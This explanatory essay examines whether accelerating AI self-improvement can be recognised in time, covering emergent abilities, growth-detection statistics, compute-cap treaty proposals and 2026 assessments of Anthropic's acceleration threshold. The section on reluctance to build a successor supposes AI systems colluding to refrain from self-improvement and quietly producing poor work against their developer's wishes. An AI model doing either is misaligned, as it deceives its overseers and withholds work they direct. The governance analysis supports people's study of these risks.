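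A human bottleneck can also ease quickly. Suppose AI does its share of a project almost instantly. If people still do 10 per cent of the original work, the project goes ten times as fast as before, and if they do 1 per cent, it goes a hundred times as fast. Steady progress in automation would then produce most of the acceleration when little human work remains.

Narayanan also suggests that AI might raise the output of individual researchers without speeding up science as a whole, and he thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If he is right, a company could mistake a large increase in papers and code for acceleration. It could also fail to recognise a real acceleration until later, which supports the opposing view that the change may not be visible in time.

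### Reluctance to build a successor

AI systems might themselves slow the change. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that an AI about to build a more capable AI would face the same danger people face now, because it could not be sure of its successor's goals. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the new system begins taking apart the hardware the old one runs on. Copying the original goal into the successor may not help, because the successor would still gain by getting rid of its rival if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself.

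Salib thinks that whether AI systems improve themselves depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving themselves, understanding the danger of doing so, and ensuring that a more capable system keeps the right goals. An AI that could improve itself before it understood the danger might do so. But understanding the danger seems to require only roughly human intelligence, and humans have not solved the problem of controlling a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human level if the decision is up to the AI systems. He also argues that they could collectively refrain from self-improvement, because software agents may find it easier than people do to make binding arrangements with each other.

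For now, companies decide whether to build the next model, and their systems help when asked. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its products and tools. An AI that delayed research against its developer's wishes would already be partly out of control. It might quietly produce poor work, and outsiders could easily mistake the delay for a natural slowdown.

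### Jumps in the history of technology

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the record arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it exceeded ten years and large if it reached 100. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure plainly departed from it.

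The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one substantial jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. But the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend. Image recognition accuracy didn't jump that far either when AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom, appeared in 2012, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

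Twelve out of 38 overstates the usual rate of jumps, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a separate list of 50 technologies, found 12 with apparently big jumps, and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of these, or 4 in 50.

Even these counts depend on what people measure and how they extend the trend. The atomic bomb was a leap in energy per weight but not clearly in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven substantial jumps when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a continuously accelerating curve.

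Most of the large jumps on the list, such as the atomic explosion, were obvious without years of data. A feedback threshold like the one in the uranium comparison would show up as a change in the speed of progress, with no leap at the crossing. The closest parallel in the study is the land speed record, which had been rising by about 1.8 miles an hour each year and was rising by 164 soon after the first jet-powered record. The jet engine was plainly visible, but the first record set with it was not a substantial jump and gave little hint of the faster growth that followed.

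### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations scored near zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, but scores rose sharply above that level.

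Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit for a partly correct one. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time scores 11 per cent. At 90 per cent per digit it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

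This makes jumps easier to predict but doesn't make their effects gradual. A cyberattack that requires ten consecutive steps succeeds only if every step does. Defenders could anticipate a jump in successful attacks by tracking success on individual steps, but would have little warning if they counted only completed attacks.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a jump in performance during training. They taught a small network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network first memorised its examples and failed on all others. Much later, it quite abruptly began to answer new problems correctly. They examined the network's internal workings and found that it had learned a method based on trigonometry. They then measured how far this method had developed at each stage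 of training, and found that it had been growing steadily well before the test scores improved.

So a smooth measure existed all along, but Nanda and colleagues could construct it only after they understood the finished network. Late recognition would work the same way in practice, with people learning from the jump what they should have been measuring.

Later findings are more mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain point, even under smoother scoring. This suggests that scoring alone does not explain some thresholds. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a particular task made the ability appear in weaker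 models. In some cases, this made it possible to predict a jump in models with up to four times as much training compute. Developers can therefore get some warning if they know which ability to look for, but a fourfold increase can be as little as one generation of models.

### Tests for runaway improvement

If the warning lies in how fast AI improves, companies could look for it in their own records. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, proposed such a test. Let *I* be a measure of capability. Plot the speed of improvement against *I*, with both on logarithmic scales, and the slope of the line is

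p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

If *p* stays above 1, improvement grows more than in proportion to capability, and mathematically, capability *I* reaches infinity in a finite time unless something stops it. This cannot happen if *p* stays at or below 1, as long as outside resources do not grow without limit. The test estimates the slope *p* over a moving window of data and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1 by more than the margin of error. Limits on electricity, memory or data transfer can also rule out a runaway.

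In the feedback model, where *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*. So an *r* of 1.1 gives a slope of 1.09, and an *r* of 1.5 gives 1.33. Jafari and colleagues supply a formula for how much data it takes to tell such slopes from 1:

m ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / (δ² τ²)

Here *m* is the number of independent readings, *δ* is how far the slope lies above 1, *σ* is the noise in the measured speed and *τ* is how widely capability varies over the window. The two *z* terms set the risk of false alarm and the chance of detection. If these are 5 per cent and 80 per cent, the square of the terms' sum is about 6.2.

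If the speed measurements are off by about 20 per cent and capability doubles once during the window, detecting an *r* of 1.5 would take about 56 readings in eleven months, and detecting an *r* of 1.1 would take about 750 in a year. Over five doublings, 30 readings would be enough to detect an *r* of 1.1, but those doublings would take more than four years.

Measuring more often is of limited help, because speed is calculated from the difference between two readings, and both contain errors. If capability doubles in a year, it rises about 6 per cent a month. With an error of 2 per cent in each reading, the error in the monthly difference is nearly 3 per cent, about half the rise the company is trying to measure. The differences between daily readings would be almost entirely noise.

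The choice of scale causes a more basic problem. An index that reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, with its speed always in proportion to its level, has a slope of exactly 1. Adding 1 to every reading gives 2, 3, 5 and 9. The speeds are the same, but the slope becomes 1.7 between the first two readings and 1.2 between the last two, so ordinary exponential growth looks like a runaway. Jafari and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by setting the index to zero on a reference date, but both the date and the choice of tests are conventions. They say that relabelling the scale leaves their results unchanged, which is true of whether growth really reaches infinity but not of the slope a company would measure.

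The paper acknowledges that real data are noisy and that companies revise them, and it suggests statistical corrections, but it does not apply the tests to actual records. It also treats a sustained failure to find a slope above 1, together with evidence of physical limits, as a certificate of safety. That is risky when data are scarce. With monthly readings and 20 per cent noise, the test would miss an *r* of 1.5 about seven times in ten over the first doubling. Such tests might confirm a strong acceleration after a year or two, but they are not precise enough to show that a company is safely below the threshold.

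### Rules that adapt

If change is gradual, governments can learn as it happens and do not have to set a single threshold in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to treat better information as a goal in itself. Their proposals include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and research into how criminals use AI. They expect these measures to help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

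Narayanan and Kapoor oppose rules that try to restrict powerful AI to a few developers. The knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If most products relied on a few approved models, one flaw could also affect all of those products at once. They would rather encourage competition and open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course.

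California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a state department must recommend updates to its definitions every year. A badly placed threshold does less damage here than in a ban, because a company just above it only has to file reports.

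Narayanan does not reject every prohibition, and he calls closed-loop self-improvement, with no people in the process, a more tractable target for regulation than any compute threshold. Such a rule would rest on a difference in kind, but regulators would have to recognise when the loop had closed, which would be hard if people still signed off on every proposal.

Rules that adapt also have to adapt quickly enough. The review *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It describes Davidson's 2023 forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. Under that forecast, if legislators began drafting a law when AI could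 do a fifth of the work and took as long as the EU did, AI would be able to do the rest before the law came into force.

Yudkowsky thought that even though Covid spread in fairly predictable waves, regulators kept to their usual pace and governments made little effort to build more vaccine factories. But regulators did authorise the first vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, partly because they already had emergency procedures. To react as quickly to AI, governments would have to agree beforehand on the numerical thresholds that would trigger each response.

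## The case for an early line on something measurable

People who expect to recognise the danger only afterwards have to choose a threshold now. Most of them concede that the exact figure will look arbitrary, but argue that plenty of good laws rest on such figures. Most American states, for example, set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 per cent, although no driver becomes dangerous at exactly that level. Research on crashes rules out a limit ten times higher, and a fixed number saves police and drivers from arguing over who is drunk.

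They also argue that drawing the line too late is a worse mistake than drawing it too early. An early line delays the benefits of better AI, while a late one may be useless because nobody can go back. If a discontinuity becomes visible only after it is crossed, waiting for clearer evidence risks the worse mistake. Testing each new model and stopping at the first dangerous one would not solve this. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that such tests miss any danger that nobody has thought of. They prefer to limit computation, which a developer has to use before a dangerous ability can appear.

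### A cap on training compute

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve them in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models.

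Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a limit of 10^24 training operations because it is below the level at which they would expect danger from 2025 methods and leaves some room for methods to improve. The limit was low even for 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had been trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Companies could keep running those models, but new ones would have to stay within the limit. The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

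The lower threshold has a more practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A hobbyist would be unlikely to pass that point by accident, and models trained with that much computation had so far proved harmless. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24. The draft therefore lets people keep up to sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, without monitoring, and requires larger groups of chips to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The 10^23 cap exists because anyone can download many of the older models. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

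The limits have reasons behind them and fit together, because chips that escape monitoring would be too slow to break the ban in any reasonable time. But those reasons support a range of values and don't favour 10^24 over 2 × 10^24, and Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses that need further study. All three limits are powers of ten, like the sums of money that almost everyone named in Schelling's puzzle, and this may help negotiators settle on them. A number also prevents quarrels over wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which was easier to apply than a ban on "large" tests would have been.

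A compute cap alone would not stop AI from advancing, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, by about two-thirds a year according to the estimate used in the draft treaty. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. If researchers made such a discovery anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for up to thirty days while the United States and China decided whether to keep the change.

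Scher and colleagues also explain why they would not delay a halt. Until a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training. After that, they also have to control how people use the model on ordinary data-centre computers, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. An AI that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, since it might find methods that make up for a lack of hardware. During a delay, chips would also keep spreading, and governments might build secret facilities. This is a strong argument for acting early because it holds wherever the danger lies. It favours stopping before a model can do most AI research, but it doesn't show how long before.

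### Breakout time

Another way to choose a line is to estimate how long a cheat would need to get from it to the danger. Arms-control experts call this the breakout time, and it shaped the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal aimed to extend that to at least a year.

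The 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, from about 19,000 installed, and cut Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300. It also limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, when a weapon needs about 90 per cent. Nothing special happens to uranium at 3.67 per cent, and the limits make sense only in combination. By a rough calculation, one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting with the permitted stock would have saved Iran about 900 of those units. The remaining 4,500 are about what 5,060 centrifuges of Iran's oldest type could do in a year.

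A proposal of September 2026 would apply the same method to AI. The dangers it defines are fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and the ability to help someone release a new and deadly virus. Even with the most capable permitted model, a skilled and well-funded team would have to be two to three years away from achieving either. The author thinks governments need only one year to react but wants the extra time in case of error, and admits that the one-year figure is itself somewhat arbitrary.

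Governments could reach the same breakout time in different ways, for example by allowing a stronger model but fewer chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, the permitted level would come down. The author believes full self-improvement may be only one or two years away at the current pace. On that estimate, a breakout time of two to three years would already require undoing some progress, and the proposal suggests deleting the most capable models at the time. Like the 10^24 cap, this would set the line below the frontier.

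The analogy with uranium is closer in one respect than the proposal allows. The proposal contrasts uranium, where every kilogram takes the same work, with AI, where each advance makes the next one faster. But enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes nearly three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent, so a country with a large low-enriched stock is much nearer to a bomb than the percentages suggest. Negotiators coped with this because physicists could calculate how much work remained. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because the amount of work left and the speed at which a given number of chips would do it are both unknown.

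### A two-month time horizon

Others would draw the line at a level of ability. The research organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt once an independent body measures a horizon of two months. The figure comes from an estimate that a good researcher needs about two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The author calls it "somewhat arbitrary" and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance to replace OpenAI's own threshold, which the author considers vague and much too late.

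The post estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months and expresses the hope that this leaves roughly two years to prepare, some of which has now passed. Two years is almost seven doublings, so the horizon would grow about 115-fold. If a two-month horizon means two months of working time, about 330 hours, the horizon at the start was about three hours. If it means two calendar months, about 1,460 hours, the starting horizon was nearly thirteen hours. The two readings are about two doublings apart, or seven and a half months of progress. Negotiators could prevent this discrepancy by defining the unit, which people may otherwise assume they already understand.

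A time horizon measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but METR can measure a model's time horizon only after somebody has trained the model. If the first model above the line were far above it, the halt would come after the danger already existed. The draft treaty avoids this by limiting training runs before they start, but it uses a cruder measure.

### How long a margin lasts

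However governments choose the line, the safety margin lasts for

warning time = (doublings between line and danger) × (doubling time)

Suppose the danger lies at a horizon of sixteen months, three doublings beyond the two-month line. The table shows how much margin remains when one assumption fails, and when a second fails too.

| | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
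| As planned | 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 months |
| Progress runs twice as fast | 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 months |
| The danger is also one doubling nearer | 2 | 1.75 | 3.5 months |

Both errors are plausible. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Experts also misjudge the pace over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, revisits forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January. By the following month, the forecasts on software engineering already looked much too conservative.

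The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each took 76 per cent as long as the one before, as software doublings do in Chan and colleagues' worked example, the three doublings in the first row would take 8.2 months. The margin shrinks fastest once self-improvement has begun, when governments most need it.

METR used a margin of this kind when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the trend in time horizons aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose a low risk if trends held. It could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from a much better algorithm. The last two rows of the table give less than six months' warning, so a judgement like this could be out of date before the next one was due.

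Warning time is only enough if it exceeds the time needed to detect a breach and respond. The draft treaty would give a government accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If that failed, the United States and China could order an inspection, though either could block it. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, so the process could take about a week from complaint to inspection. Under the Iran deal, a dispute over access to a suspected site could last 24 days. Either process would fit into three and a half months, with time left to act.

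However, someone first has to notice the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable*, estimate that detecting hidden computing capacity breaks down at around 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, even without active concealment. On the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours and 10^26 in about four months. A secret project could therefore break the 10^24 limit before anyone had filed a complaint. For this reason, the draft would use sales records, chip registers, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections as well as efforts to spot data centres from outside.

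Governments also could not build this system after the alarm. The draft gives them 120 days just to locate their larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities, which is longer than the three and a half months in the table's last row. It also requires a year's notice to leave, which is longer than even the planned margin of 10.5 months. A country that resumed training on the day it gave notice could therefore reach the danger before its membership ended. To prevent this, the draft would make a departing country give up or disable its chips during the notice period.

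Governments could lengthen the margin without moving the line. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough of them. They reject this because it would also end the safe uses of existing AI. Instead, they accept a shorter breakout time and rely on monitoring to catch a violator early.

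Governments can also work backwards through the formula to choose a line. Suppose they want twelve months to respond, plan for the horizon doubling every 1.75 months, and allow for the danger being one doubling nearer than their best guess. They then need a margin of almost eight doublings, which puts the line at about 1/230 of the horizon at which they suspect the danger begins. If they suspect it begins at two working months, the line is just under an hour and a half, which leading models passed in 2025. If they suspect it begins at two working years, the line is about 17 hours.

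A government that accepts these assumptions can't defend a line one or two doublings short of the danger, and it can see why cautious proposals set the line below what the most advanced models can already do. But the answer moved from an hour and a half to 17 hours only because the assumed location of the danger changed, and nobody knows where the danger is. Better measurement of today's models would not settle this. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. They also want a substantial margin because the tests are imprecise. Lowering the threshold this way would keep it at a steady level of ability, but people would still have to guess how far that level is from the danger.

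### A line around the research process

Drawing the line at a change in how companies do research might avoid the need to guess how far away a discontinuity is. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, announced a project on recursive self-improvement with an initial grant of $875,000. It observed that no agreed signals existed for when self-improving behaviour should prompt closer monitoring. The project aims to identify such thresholds and work out with developers and governments how to escalate once a system reaches one. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of the project's series, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

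If the institute can make that distinction precise, there would be a reason to draw the line there. Regulators would look at how a company has arranged its people and its AI systems, and the question would resemble "gas or no gas" more than "how much gas". But routine development is already heavily automated. Scribner cites an OpenAI employee who described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments and people directing them. A company could move gradually from there to full self-improvement, with people directing a little less each month.

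*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI Begins to Build Itself", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, proposes five levels, each with stricter rules than the last.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation, stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes to the system's structure | Limited resources, compulsory outside tests |
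| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence, continuous audit |
| 5 | Improves itself in a complete loop | No unsupervised development, international assessment |

Some of these steps are easier to recognise than others. An inspector could check whether a goal is fixed or whether the AI may propose its own hypotheses, but "most of the research" at level 4 is a share, and people can dispute where to set the threshold for any share. Huxiu adds a rule that a company must separate the stages of research, so that no single system proposes changes, makes them and then judges the results. This rule sets a clearer line because the judging is either separate or it isn't. A company might still obey the letter of the rule by having one copy of a model judge another copy's work, so the rule would have to define what counts as a different system.

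Such a line would also leave an unknown margin of time. A company at level 3 might reach level 5 in three years or three months, and the timing can't be predicted from its level. Governments could use the levels to decide which companies to watch, but they would still need to estimate how fast those companies are advancing to decide when development should stop.

### The cost of a line placed too early

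Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. The halt might also last for decades, since the draft would lift restrictions only after research on controlling AI had been succeeding for years.

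They answer that people could keep using existing models, and that the treaty would permit specialised systems for work such as medical diagnosis and driving and could allow exemptions above the limits. They weigh the remaining losses against the chance of human extinction, which many experts put at around 10 per cent, and argue that no other industry would be allowed to take a risk of that size. They think a halt would concentrate power less than a race would, because a race could leave a handful of people in charge of superintelligence. They also argue that governments could resume development if they stopped too early, but could not undo a superintelligence.

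The exemptions help less than they seem to. Much of the hope for medicine rests on general models that could speed up all kinds of research, and the treaty is designed to prevent those models. An early line therefore harms people, even if nobody can identify them, because starting again later would not help those who died in the meantime of diseases that such models might have cured.

Whether stopping early is worth the lost benefits depends on how bad it would be to cross a discontinuity and how likely the next step is to cross one. If another doubling would bring benefits of 1 and a crossing would do harm of 1,000 on the same scale, stopping is better whenever the chance of crossing during that doubling is above one in a thousand. People who think the loss would be total therefore have reason to stop if they believe the danger could be close, even if they don't know precisely where it is.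 People who expect to recover from a crossing need much better evidence of where the danger is before they give up the benefits.

Placing a line early is also politically difficult, because governments would have to give something up while nothing looks wrong. In the comments on *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one commenter wanted to stop immediately, arguing that every new model shortens the remaining path and makes a later pause more drastic. The reply was that stopping now would be ideal, but that people would more readily accept a line in the future. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* agrees with the commenter, partly because the economic reasons to continue grow as AI improves. It concedes that widespread job losses might cause enough public anger to outweigh this, but argues against waiting for them. A note to the post adds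 that AI may already be at human level by the time governments have the support and the laws for a pause.

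## Whether faster AI research was recognised in time in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined a threshold for AI self-improvement at which they promise to take extra precautions. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold, which makes 2026 the first real test of whether people notice when a company crosses one.

### The two thresholds

Anthropic's threshold, set in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, is an early-warning threshold, a level at which a developer has promised to treat a danger as near and to act. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation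 of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Because an expected speed-up can meet the first condition, the company can act on a forecast before it has the data to confirm it.

OpenAI placed its "Critical" level much further along. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist. It is also Critical if it produces a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promises to halt development at this level until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

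OpenAI calls the superhuman researcher a leading indicator and the fivefold pace a lagging one, and the lag is long. Six months at five times the 2024 pace produces two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. At four weeks a generation, OpenAI would have built about six new generations of models before it could confirm the faster pace. This delay is a large part of the case for replacing the threshold with an earlier one, such as the two-month time horizon. Anthropic's threshold has a milder version of the same problem, since a company that waits for a year of data to confirm a doubling makes two years of progress in that time.

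### Anthropic's reports from February to September

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the danger from automated research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed, but mostly because of other evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do the research. METR thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate because it relied on a small staff survey, of a type that is hard to answer accurately, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. The July threshold covers that possibility.

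The signs in the spring were ambiguous. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Up to Opus 4.6, its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of it. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. The trend might have become steeper, or Anthropic might have built one unusually good model.

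More readily available figures were harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the rate at which the company's models improved.

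The combined revenue of the leading AI companies also seemed to be accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that it had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, excluding Google's Gemini. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, was becoming a larger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year. This would have happened even if neither company had started growing faster.

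On 14 August Anthropic published its second risk report, which assessed its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI was now making the company's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that the pace had doubled. Anthropic still rated the risk as "low". An outside summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the company as less confident in that rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

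Anthropic was less sure in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version of the report that Anthropic gave METR had a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

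Few people outside Anthropic could have detected the difference. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, could request an external review but had not done so. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, and considered whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. But METR did not intend this work to check whether the company had met any particular threshold.

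Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did publicly warn about the speed of progress that month. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes an essay of 12 September in which he urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI models. Readers of the essay did not know that his company's private estimate was already so close to its own threshold.

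### METR's assessment

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic amended its prospectus for investors to add that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published two reports.

The main study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on the closest look outsiders had yet taken at a company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

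METR got the unreleased models' scores and, as Brinsa points out, the dates when most employees could start using them, but it did not ask to try the models. The scores and dates let METR place these models on the same timeline as the released ones. It then compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
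| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The test scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic's pace had hardly changed or had nearly tripled. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

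METR's overall judgement was not unanimous, and it also drew on evidence that METR could not publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. The policy uses a slightly different baseline, which is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate had been a fifth higher than Anthropic's average for those months, a 1.9-fold acceleration on METR's measure would be only about 1.6-fold on the policy's.

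METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On those figures, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

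Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers could not check this finding because Anthropic had removed the details about bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the removed information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

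Publishing the removed evidence might not have ended the disagreement. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

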